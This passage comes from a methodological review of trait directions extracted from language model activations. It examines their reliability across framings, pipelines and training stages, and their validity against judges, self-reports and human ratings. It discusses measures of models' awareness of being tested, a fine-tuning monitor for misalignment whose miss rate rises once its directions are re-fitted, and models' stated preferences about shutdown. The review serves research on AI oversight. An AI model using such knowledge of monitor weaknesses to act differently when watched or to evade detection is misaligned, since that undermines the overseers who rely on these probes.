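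The discriminant's advantage is harder to obtain with real activations. An activation with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and a few hundred pairs are far too few to estimate them well. This may help explain why, in the comparison of English, Hausa and Yoruba, the difference of means gave more similar directions across the two halves of the data than a trained classifier did.

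Braun compared three of the formulas on 36 datasets, using 500 activations from each side. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the difference of means but hardly at all along the other two directions. Separation along the difference of means did not correlate significantly with separation along the discriminant. The lack of overlap is weak evidence, however, because Braun measured it on the same activations used to fit the directions. With 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, some direction can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only a test on new examples would show whether the discriminant captures something that the difference of means misses.

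More flexible classifiers don't necessarily help either. When *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* replaced a linear classifier with a small neural network, the average AUROC across 13 models fell by 0.001, even with a million labelled examples.

### Directions for correct code

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, varied most of these choices together. They used correct and incorrect programs to extract directions from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested two formulas, two token positions and several framings on the benchmarks HumanEval (short, self-contained problems) and BigCodeBench (problems that use external software libraries). A direction succeeded on a task if the correct program scored highest among four candidates, so chance is 25%.

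An earlier study used the first principal component, the last token, and a test-time prompt that asked about correctness. On BigCodeBench, this combination was right 40% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. Using the difference of means, an average over the response tokens, and a neutral prompt raised this to between 71% and 77%. Testing only the original combination would therefore have greatly underestimated how well the activations predict correctness.

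The difference of means generally beat the principal component on both benchmarks, and it was the only choice whose better option never reversed. The token position did reverse. With a neutral prompt and the difference of means, the results were:

| Benchmark | Last token | Average over the response |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48–54% | 71–77% |
| HumanEval | 65–75% | 50–64% |

When Ribeiro and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, token position explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, because its effects were opposite across benchmarks and cancelled out. The pooled result therefore understates how much token position matters on individual benchmarks.

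The difference of means also scored lower when the layer was chosen on separate programs from the same benchmark. Averaged over the other settings, it scored 56.7% on BigCodeBench, compared with 61.6% at the layer that was best on the test programs. On HumanEval the figures were 52.8% and 61.7%. The higher figures assume a perfect choice of layer, which requires knowing the answers in advance, so users should expect the lower ones.

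The loss in accuracy was much larger when the validation programs differed from those in the task. Ribeiro and colleagues also made closely matched pairs by introducing a single bug into each correct program. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated new pairs of this kind with 83.3% accuracy, but it picked the correct candidate in the original task only 19.6% of the time. Choosing the layer on ordinary benchmark programs instead of the matched pairs raised this to 32.9%, most of the way to the 36.8% that the best possible layer would have given. But even at its best layer, this direction was 24.8 points worse than one extracted from ordinary correct and incorrect solutions.

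## Can scores along a direction be used to compare models?

Scores from a single framing are a poor basis for comparing models. When Noël compared four models on awareness of being tested, their ranking depended far more on the framing than on consistent differences between the models. Averaging over many framings helps, but reliable rankings may need more framings than anyone has tried. Comparing one model before and after training is easier in one respect, because researchers can use the same framing both times, but training may also change the direction.

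Raw trait scores can't be compared between models, because different models' activations don't share coordinates or a scale. Researchers therefore extract a separate direction from each model and compare how well each separates two sets of texts, usually by AUROC. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that comparing populations requires measurement invariance, meaning that test items measure the same thing in each group. Using the same prompts in every model doesn't guarantee this, because models can respond to the same prompt in different ways.

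### Splitting a score into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much a score depends on the conditions of measurement. The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, meaning the things that the scores are supposed to tell apart. Here, these are models. Any condition that could reasonably have been different, such as the framing or the test items, is a facet. The researcher then measures every model under every combination of conditions and splits each score into parts:

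score = overall mean + model + framing + item + (model × framing) + (model × item) + (framing × item) + residual

The model part is the difference between a model's average over all conditions and the overall mean. The framing part is how much a framing raises or lowers scores in all models equally. The model × framing part, called an interaction, is any further effect a framing has on a particular model. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance, so each accounts for a percentage of it.

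Whether a part of the variation in scores counts as error depends on how the scores will be used. A framing that adds 0.05 to every model's score doesn't affect their ranking, but it can change whether a model scores above 0.8. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is for rankings and correlations, so it counts as error only the residual and the interactions that involve models. A stricter coefficient, Φ, also counts the parts that shift all models together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends Φ when the level of a score matters, as with a cut-off.

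Here are some invented scores for two models under two framings:

| | Exam framing | Monitored-trial framing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The monitored-trial framing raises the average score by 0.10, which doesn't affect how the models rank. The two models have the same average across framings, so the main effect of model is zero. But B leads by 0.04 under the exam framing and A leads by 0.04 under the monitored-trial framing, so there is an interaction between model and framing.

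Ordinary noise would be less of a problem, because using more test items would shrink any lead B owed to the particular items chosen. But B really does score higher under the exam framing, so more items would only make a researcher using that framing more confident that B is ahead. A researcher using the monitored-trial framing would become equally confident of the opposite, and both would report small error bars.

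### Four models under 36 pairs of framings

Noël ran this kind of analysis on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the 36 pairs of framings described earlier. A model's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, on 400 prompts labelled as testing or ordinary use. The table shows three pairs that share the monitored-trial framing and differ only in how they describe ordinary use:

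| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the agent framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who used the private chat would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation with model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 and negative for 15.

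Correlations across only four models are often extreme by chance. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent ones would typically range from about −0.95 to +0.95. The observed range is therefore about what one would expect if size had no consistent effect.

Different pairs of framings give different trends, but the trend for each pair is fairly repeatable across test items. When Noël split the items into halves and recomputed all 36 trends on each half, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for the smaller number of items.

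In the full analysis, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. For a single pair of framings, Eρ² was 0.018 and Φ was 0.014. Eρ² is roughly the correlation to expect between two independent measurements, so if two researchers each chose their own framings and items and scored the same models, their scores would correlate at about 0.02.

The rankings lead to the same conclusion without a variance model. Kendall's W is 1 if all framings rank the models identically and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Here it was 0.066, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.04 between pairs of framings. In simulations of the same design where the models really differed, the median W was 0.740.

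### Why more framings help and more items don't

Noël gives the coefficient for an average over k framings and n blocks of items as

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/kn)

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw is the model × framing variance (w stands for "wrapper"), σ²_mi is the model × item variance, and σ²_res is the residual variance. If σ²_m is set to 1, the published coefficients imply that the others are roughly 46, 3.4 and 32. The study used four blocks of items, so for one pair of framings

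Eρ² = 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 32/4) = 0.018

Ten times as many items would shrink the last two terms to almost nothing, but would leave the 46 unchanged because it is divided only by k. Here is what the formula gives for other designs:

| Pairs of framings (k) | Blocks of items (n) | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |
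| 280 | 40 | 0.80 |

Adding framings raises the coefficient much more, but with only four blocks of items it can't exceed 0.54, because more framings don't reduce the model × item variance. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard, would take about 280 unrelated pairs of framings and ten times as many items. Noël's 36 pairs reuse six texts on each side, so they raise the coefficient less than 36 unrelated pairs would. The coefficient for the whole set is 0.257.

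Researchers can avoid this requirement by making a narrower claim. In generalizability theory, a facet is fixed if the researcher doesn't want to generalise beyond the conditions used. If the framing is fixed, the model × framing part counts as a real difference between models, and the coefficient for one pair of framings becomes (1 + 46)/55.85, or 0.84. The scores are then a fairly reliable measure of how models respond to two particular paragraphs, although they provide almost no information about which model is more aware of being tested. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* accepts such higher figures only for the narrower claim, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

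### Where "about nine framings" comes from

Noël also estimates that about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.80, but this estimate uses a larger variance between models than the one measured. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, reported scores spanning 0.102 for the same four models, whose averages over Noël's framings span only 0.023. Variance grows with the square of the spread, so if Manek's spread reflected real differences between the models, σ²_m would be 20 or more times larger. In the formula above, nine framings are enough if σ²_m is about 27 instead of 1.

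The weakness of this estimate is that Manek's scores came from a single contrast set, so their spread includes the effect of that set's wording on each model. The extra framings are supposed to remove this error. Noël calls the estimate charitable and calculates that 56 evaluation framings are needed when the measured variances are used and the two sides of the contrast are treated as separate facets. For OLMo-2, another model family, the measured variances give ten without any borrowed assumption. Nine is thus a reasonable guess for families whose models really differ, but probably much too low for Qwen2.5.

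### Pipeline choices that papers leave out

Even researchers who use the same prompts can get different scores. Noël wrote twelve pipelines that all fit one published description of the method. They differed in details such as which layers they searched, whether they dropped blank tokens before averaging, whether they shortened long prompts, and how the prompt file marked line endings. The choice of pipeline accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other source. At one point in the project, changing the line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

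A pipeline that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking within a study, but it does make scores from different papers incomparable. Pipelines also seem to change rankings. In this four-facet analysis, the coefficient was 0.526 for a fixed pipeline and 0.041 when generalising over pipelines. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.018, which came from a different analysis.

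The chat template, which marks where the user's and the model's turns begin and end, is another such choice. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tried three templates on GPT-OSS-20B and found that the default gave a substantially higher score than the other two. They suggest this is because the model's developers had optimised the default template. If so, using one template for all models could favour some of them, but using each model's own template would make the prompts differ.

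### The two studies of model size

Chaudhary and colleagues tested 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that awareness of being tested increases predictably with size. Manek tested 11 models from three families and disagreed with that conclusion. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586 as models got larger. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.711 to 0.792 across the three smallest models, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion parameters and then partly recovered.

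The increase in scores with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remains after the one correction Noël could apply. Picking the best of many layers inflates scores, and larger models often have more layers to pick from. Subtracting the expected inflation lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561. With 15 models, the 95% interval for the corrected correlation is roughly 0.07 to 0.83, and it would be wider if it accounted for the resemblance between models from the same family.

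The trend holds after this correction but might not hold under a different framing, and testing that would require running all 15 models again. Noël also found that two of the released score files seem to have their rows and columns swapped relative to the others, and that the sign of the relationship with size depends on which orientation is right. He takes no position on which is right and has contacted the researchers.

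Manek's other main claim is that the best layer shifts with model size, but the estimates of that layer are too imprecise to confirm the claim or rule it out.

Noël attributes the disagreement over the sign to framing. Framing could cause such a disagreement, but it probably didn't cause this one, because both studies appear to have computed their directions from the same 203 contrasting questions, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote. The studies did test different models. Only the Gemma and Llama families appear in both, in different generations, and the pipelines may also have differed.

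The two studies also treated Qwen differently. Chaudhary and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because its scores didn't rise with model size, and they suspected that the models had been trained on the test material. But small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under 18 of Noël's 36 pairs of framings. Such training should raise a model's score under any framing, so this pattern is weak evidence of it. Manek tested for memorisation and found no signs of it, although the tests could not rule out subtler kinds of exposure.

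### Other models and other traits

The 0.8% and the 0.018 come from only four models. Even if each model's true score were known exactly, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from four normally distributed values would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. Studies with slightly more models also have wide intervals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for five models' results on safety benchmarks, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

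Noël repeated the experiment on two more families. The coefficients below are on a slightly different basis from the 0.018, so that the three families can be compared:

| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Variance due to models | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Eρ² for one pair of framings | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.263 |
| Model × framing variance ÷ model × item variance | 13.4 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
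| Correlation with size | −0.99 to +0.94 | −0.62 to +1.00 | −0.84 to +1.00 |
| Pairs with a positive correlation | 58% | 67% | 83% |

In all three families, framing affects the ranking more than the choice of items does, a single pair of framings is far from reliable, and the score can rise or fall with model size depending on the framing. But the magnitudes differ a lot between families. In OLMo-2, the score rises with size under most framings, so there may be a real trend that a single framing would fail to show about one time in six.

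Noël's variance analysis covers only awareness of being tested, and other traits could be more or less sensitive to framing. Some evidence suggests that the problem is wider. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a finding by Natarajan and colleagues that the prompts used to fit a probe account for 70.6% of the variance in its AUROC on fixed test data.

Comparisons based on models' answers instead of their activations can have the same weakness. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or memory loss, using five prompt formats. The main analysis excluded three models that gave too few usable answers. For the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. The reliability coefficient with all five formats was 0.348, and Hung estimates that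 reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

### The same model before and after training

If a model is scored with the same framing before and after training, any effect the framing has equally on both versions cancels out of the change in score. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues handle pretests and posttests this way, estimating how strongly each source of error correlates between the two occasions. If the model × framing variance, σ²_mw, is the same on both occasions and the framing effects correlate at ρ, they add 2σ²_mw(1 − ρ) to the variance of the change. With ρ = 0.9, that is 0.2σ²_mw, compared with 2σ²_mw for two models whose framing effects are unrelated.

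*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved a Qwen model along a direction for preferring owls, using three differently worded sets of prompts. All three showed a large change (8.3, 8.1 and 6.7). In another run, a penalty during training kept the movement to 0.005 on the first set, but it was 0.36 and 1.12 on the other two. Measuring with only the first set would have overestimated how well the penalty worked. The three sets agreed less for some other animals, and the results for dogs were unstable.

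A second difficulty is that the direction itself may move during training. Suppose a text's activation is (5, 0) before training and (4, 3) afterwards, while the trait direction turns from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6):

| | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Old direction (1, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| New direction (0.8, 0.6) | 4 | 5 |

The score falls along the old direction and rises along the new one, but measuring each version with its own direction gives 5 both times. Training has rotated the activation and the direction together, so the fall and the rise may not reflect any change in the trait. If the activation had instead moved to (6.4, 4.8), the score would have risen from 5 to 6.4 along the old direction and from 4 to 8 along the new one. Scoring both versions with both directions is an easy check, and a change is more credible if the two directions agree on its sign.

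Rotations of this size occur during training. Heidari and colleagues extracted a direction for being tested at each stage of OLMo-3's training. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity with the later ones of 0.72 (an angle of 44 degrees) in the 7B model and 0.83 (34 degrees) in the 32B model. The direction barely moved after supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example conversations, and directions from later stages had similarities of at least 0.998 with each other. A fixed direction is therefore much safer for comparing two of these later stages than for comparing one of them with the base model.

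Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models derived from it, even when the underlying direction has rotated. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a logistic-regression probe to recognise harmful requests and applied it unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and safe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUROC changed only by −0.011 to +0.027. In the models trained on reasoning outputs, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation there wasn't specific to harmfulness.

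However, AUROC depends only on the order of scores within a model, so it doesn't show whether scores have shifted overall. In the same study, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the models trained on reasoning outputs, using the same threshold. An auditor could mistake this for a change in how the model represents the requests' harmfulness, when its scores may simply have shifted overall.

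Extracting a new direction after training avoids using an outdated one, but any change in how well extraction works then also affects the comparison. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering a model towards "evil" had more effect after supervised fine-tuning than before. They attribute this to easier extraction from models that follow instructions, not to a change in the trait. This could also explain why Heidari and colleagues found that directions separate tests from real conversations better after fine-tuning.

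*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how much re-extracting a direction can affect results, although it compares versions of a prompt rather than stages of training. Across those versions, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when each had a newly fitted truth probe, and from 0.875 to 1.000 when all used one fixed probe. The paper concludes that fixed and refitted probes measure different things and that neither is automatically better.

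Recomputing trait directions also makes a threshold set on the old ones less reliable. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses seven trait directions to detect fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned. When it recomputed the directions from random subsets of its prompts, their cosine similarity with the originals averaged 0.94, and the AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984. But at the original threshold, the share of misaligned cases that the monitor missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Choosing a new threshold lowered the miss rate to 4.6%.

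The measured effect of training may also depend on which tokens the researcher scores. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) swapped internal states between versions of a model judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. From the middle layers onward, the states at the tokens after the text carried the effect of training on the model's answer, while those at the text's own tokens did not. A trait score averaged over the text could therefore change little even when a score from the prompt's last token changes a lot.

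## Does the direction agree with behaviour and with other measures of the trait?

Trait directions agree moderately with human judgements of personality and weakly with models' ratings of their own states. There is less evidence on whether they predict how a model behaves when it hasn't been told how to act. Some of the agreement is also weaker evidence of validity than it appears, because researchers often use the same description of a trait to produce the prompts, the test questions and the judge's scoring instructions.

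### What construct validity requires

Nobody can observe a model's sycophancy directly, so a sycophancy score can't be checked against the trait itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed this problem for human traits such as anxiety, for which no available criterion is fully valid. They proposed testing a score against all the relations that a theory of the trait predicts, which they called a nomological network.

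Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If it also correlated at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, the results would fit anxiety. Ambition would become an unlikely explanation if the test were unrelated to students' career aims and social class. Similar predictions for sycophancy might be that high-scoring models abandon correct answers when users object, and that the score is only weakly related to politeness.

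Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this idea into a procedure. A measure should agree with different methods of measuring the same trait (convergent evidence) and should not agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant evidence). A researcher needs both because every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method. In one of their examples, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The 0.74 therefore probably had more to do with how children rate their classmates than with a link between courtesy and honesty.

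Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treated all such evidence as bearing on the single question of what a score means. A measure can be too narrow and miss part of the trait, or too broad and pick up other things, such as nuisance attributes that may differ between two sets of prompts. Messick thought every assessment has both problems to some degree.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects the older approach of judging a test's validity by its correlations with other measures. It argues that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, so researchers should study how the attribute produces the score. This standard is hard for trait directions to meet, because a sycophancy score could correlate with other measures as expected even if no single tendency in the model produced those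 correlations. Steering experiments don't show that the standard is met, since they test whether the direction affects behaviour, not whether the trait affects the score. Most of the evidence on trait directions is correlational, so it fits the older approach better.

### A matrix for two traits and three methods

Suppose a researcher has 100 fine-tuned versions of a model and measures each one's sycophancy and politeness with a trait direction, a questionnaire that the model fills in, and a judge who rates its replies to users. The table gives invented correlations between the six measures. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between different measures of the same trait are in bold.

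| | Direction: sycophancy | Direction: politeness | Questionnaire: sycophancy | Questionnaire: politeness | Judge: sycophancy | Judge: politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: sycophancy | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Direction: politeness | 0.60 | (0.94) | | | | |
| Questionnaire: sycophancy | **0.25** | 0.20 | (0.90) | | | |
| Questionnaire: politeness | 0.18 | **0.30** | 0.55 | (0.90) | | |
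| Judge: sycophancy | **0.50** | 0.35 | **0.22** | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Judge: politeness | 0.33 | **0.45** | 0.16 | **0.28** | 0.40 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske would check four things:

1. The bold correlations should be clearly above zero. Here they are, though the questionnaire's are small.
2. Each bold correlation should exceed the correlations between *different* traits measured by the same two methods. The direction and the judge agree about sycophancy at 0.50, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 across traits, so they pass. The direction and the questionnaire pass only narrowly, at 0.25 compared with 0.20 and 0.18. With 100 models, a gap that small could easily be chance.
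3. A measure should agree more with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measure of a different trait. The sycophancy direction fails, because it correlates at 0.60 with the politeness direction and at only 0.50 with judged sycophancy.
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods one uses. Two traits have only one relationship, so checking this properly would take at least one more trait.

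Scores on the sycophancy and politeness directions correlate at 0.60, but the correlation is about 0.34 when a direction measures one trait and the judge measures the other. If the measures are about equally reliable, this difference suggests that something about the directions makes their scores rise and fall together. A researcher who reported only the reliability of 0.95 and the correlation of 0.50 with the judge would miss this.

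The table also gives rough limits on how much of the variation in scores reflects the trait, by a method that Cronbach and Meehl illustrated with a test of creativity. If judged behaviour captures sycophancy at least partly, a correlation of 0.50 suggests that sycophancy accounts for at least 0.50², or 25%, of the variation. If sycophancy is by definition unrelated to politeness, a correlation of 0.35 with judged politeness means that at least 12% of the variation is irrelevant. Sycophancy would then account for between 25% and 88% of the variation. This range is wide but more informative than calling the direction "validated". Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists quantify construct validity, although Cronbach and Meehl recommended it.

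### When the direction and the judge share a description

The lower limit of 25% is only as accurate as the judge. In the persona-vector pipeline, the instructions that elicit the trait, the questions and the judge's rubric all come from one description of the trait. The direction and the judge might therefore agree because both are based on the same description of sycophancy, even if that description is wrong.

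Suppose the description treats sycophancy as a mixture of praising users and agreeing with their false claims. Suppose also that half the variation in each of the direction's scores and the judge's ratings is error, and the other half is split equally between praise and agreement. The scores and ratings would then correlate at 0.50. If a second, equally reliable judge rated only agreement with false claims, its ratings would correlate with the direction's scores at 0.35. For a researcher who cares only about agreement with false claims, the 0.50 overstates how well the direction measures it.

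The matrix can't reveal this problem. Campbell and Fiske's checks detect method effects that spread across traits, such as a judge who rates fluent replies highly on every trait. But a flaw in the description of sycophancy affects only the sycophancy measures, so it raises the agreement between them without changing their correlations with politeness. The flaw therefore makes the direction look more valid on the first three checks and doesn't affect the fourth.

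Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona by a description and a rubric. They confirmed their results with a second judge model and compared the main judge with human raters. These checks protect against the quirks of one judge but not against gaps in the rubric, because anyone who follows a rubric that omits part of the trait will omit it too. In the study of occupational roles, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues acknowledge that their two behavioural measures aren't independent, since the same judge model uses the same rubrics to rate how well an answer fits a role and to guess which role it came from. As a human check, one author compared 50 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge 77.6% of the time.

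Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with no sharp line between them. When a direction and a judge are based on the same description of the trait, their agreement falls somewhere between the two. It would be closer to validity if the judge used a rubric written by someone who had never seen the extraction prompts.

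### A trait, or an instruction to act?

Most of these pipelines tell the model to show the trait. For sycophancy, for example, the resulting direction may therefore represent flattering users when instructed to rather than doing so unprompted.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem in people. If scores on a personality test change when the instructions change from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer", the test has limited validity as a measure of how people typically behave. A trait direction is derived from this kind of change. It could still be useful, because a model may use the same internal features for performed and spontaneous sycophancy, just as an actor playing an angry man may raise his voice as an angry man would, but researchers need to test that assumption.

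If both prompts give instructions, such as "be altruistic" and "be selfish", whatever the model represents about having instructions should mostly cancel out. It doesn't cancel out when the comparison is a default prompt, as in the study of occupational roles. This might explain part of the large component that all six role directions share, which could represent playing any role at all. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ruled out that the component represents answer length or a formatting instruction, but they did not identify what it does represent.

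The same study provides some of the best evidence that these directions represent more than the subject of the questions. Directions for the same role from questions inside and outside its field were much more similar than directions for different roles. The gap between the two similarities, 0.42 on Qwen and 0.22 on Llama, is more useful than either similarity alone because all roles share a component that raises both. Matching a role's direction from one set of questions to the nearest average direction from the other also identified the role at every temperature, except for Llama's cashier, whose directions from questions outside the field matched correctly in as few as 10% of runs.

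On questions outside a role's field, a judge rated at most 35% of answers as fully in role, however the role was assigned. Directions from those questions still pointed to the correct role for every role on Qwen and five of the six on Llama. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues conclude that the model represents the role even when its answers show it only subtly. But the role prompt was still in the model's context when the activations were recorded, so they may instead retain information from the prompt itself, regardless of how the model answers. The extraction discarded answers that showed little of the role, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Processing the same answers again without the role prompt would be a better test.

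Martorell and Bianchi used this control when they checked their directions for emotional and cognitive states. They told each model to reply in a particular way, such as "the happiest way possible", then removed the instruction and scored only the reply. Happy replies scored higher than sad ones, and the equivalent difference appeared in all 32 combinations of model and state, significantly in 31. The directions therefore respond to the replies and not only to the instruction. But the models were acting out states on request, so the test doesn't show that the directions detect a state that arises without a request.

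Persona vectors also help to predict how a model's personality shifts during fine-tuning, even though nobody has told the model to act that way. This would be hard to explain if the vectors represented only obedience to an instruction.

Trait scores from directions can also depend on acting in a less obvious way. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, criticise personality questionnaires because their results change with small differences in wording and mix up performed personas with real dispositions. Their alternative is to calculate

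score = s⁻ + c(s⁺ − s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are a judge's average ratings of the model's responses when prompts tell it to show or avoid the trait. The number c, limited to between 0 and 1, is how far along the line from the no-trait average to the trait average the model's activations lie under a neutral prompt. If the judge's averages are 10 and 90 and the neutral activations are a quarter of the way along, the score is 10 + 0.25 × 80, or 30.

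Ma and colleagues report that these scores are much more stable than questionnaire scores when the questionnaire or role-play setup changes, which is evidence of reliability. But both ends of the scale are performances, and a judge's ratings of them affect the score. If the judge rated the trait performance at 60 instead of 90, the score would drop to 22.5 without any change in the model's activations. A model that performs the trait more convincingly could therefore receive a higher score for its ordinary personality. One could test the method's validity by having people rate each model's neutral responses and checking whether models with higher scores also get higher ratings.

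### The model's own ratings

Martorell and Bianchi compared directions with self-reports in conversations where nobody told the model how to feel. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. After each reply, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9. They compared this rating with the score along the matching direction, averaged over the reply before the question.

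Models' ratings of themselves agreed poorly with their scores along the matching directions. The association was positive and significant in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those 13 the direction explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. Over the ten turns, models rated themselves as increasingly happy, interested and focused, while their direction scores for these states fell.

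Agreement was better when the score came from the first token of the answer to the rating question. Nineteen associations were significant and positive, and the direction explained 13.6% of the variation. But the model produces its rating from that same token, so the two measures are less independent. The rating question also moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Much of the later score therefore reflects the effect of being asked a question.

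The results also fail Campbell and Fiske's second check. Even at the later token, a rating was most strongly associated with the direction for its own state in only 9 of 32 cases. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest direction and 0.10 with the happiness direction. The similarity between the four states' directions doesn't fully explain these mismatches, because it was only partial.

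Martorell and Bianchi conclude that numeric self-reports are an unreliable measure of these states. They point out that their directions passed other tests, including one in which steering made replies sound happier or more focused to an outside judge. This makes it more likely that the ratings are wrong, but those tests all concern how replies sound. How happy a model sounds and how it answers "how happy are you?" might be two separate things, neither of them a state of happiness. As Cronbach and Meehl warned, when two measures disagree, we can't tell from that alone which one is wrong, or whether the trait exists in the form the researcher assumed.

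### Human judgements of personality

The strongest agreement with an outside measure comes from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, which compares how traits relate to each other in human ratings and in a model. The human data are 77 million ratings of fictional characters by visitors to a website, on scales such as cowardly to brave. For every pair of traits, the study can measure how strongly the ratings correlate across characters. For example, characters rated as kind also tend to be rated as forgiving. The study extracted directions for 385 of these traits from Qwen 2.5-7B and calculated how similar each pair of directions was.

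Across the 73,920 pairs of traits, the similarity between the traits' directions in the model correlated at 0.77 with the correlation between their human ratings. Leaving out pairs that people treat as near-synonyms lowered the figure only to 0.71. The two main dimensions along which the directions varied corresponded to competence and warmth, which psychologists had already found in human impressions of personality.

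Part of the match may come from the extraction itself, in which the model played characters with extreme human ratings on each trait. Traits with correlated ratings will tend to share characters, and directions from the same characters should resemble each other. As a control, the study compared prompts with and without character names. On 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with the names and 0.64 without them. The names may have raised the correlation for other reasons, such as making the model more willing to act unpleasantly, but most of the match doesn't depend on them.

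A match between relations also does not show what each direction measures. Rotating all 385 directions together by 90 degrees would leave their similarities to each other unchanged, but none of them would give the right scores any more. And a model can represent the fact that kind people tend to be forgiving without being kind itself.

The study therefore also scored real dialogue from 256 characters whom the extraction prompts had not used. It scored their lines along every direction and compared each character's profile with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33 over all traits and 0.40 over the 195 traits whose relations to other traits best matched those in the human ratings. About 95% of characters had a positive correlation over all traits. This is good evidence that the directions apply to text unlike the material they came from. The human ratings also did not come from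 a judge model or shared rubric.

The directions scored some characters incorrectly. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, and his lines scored as cold and self-interested although people rate him as warm. Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined. The study concludes that the directions pick up the persona a character presents in speech, which can differ from the character's actual personality. This might be good enough for detecting a model that flatters users openly, but it would be a serious weakness for detecting a dishonest model that sounds honest.

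### Directions that cover only part of a trait

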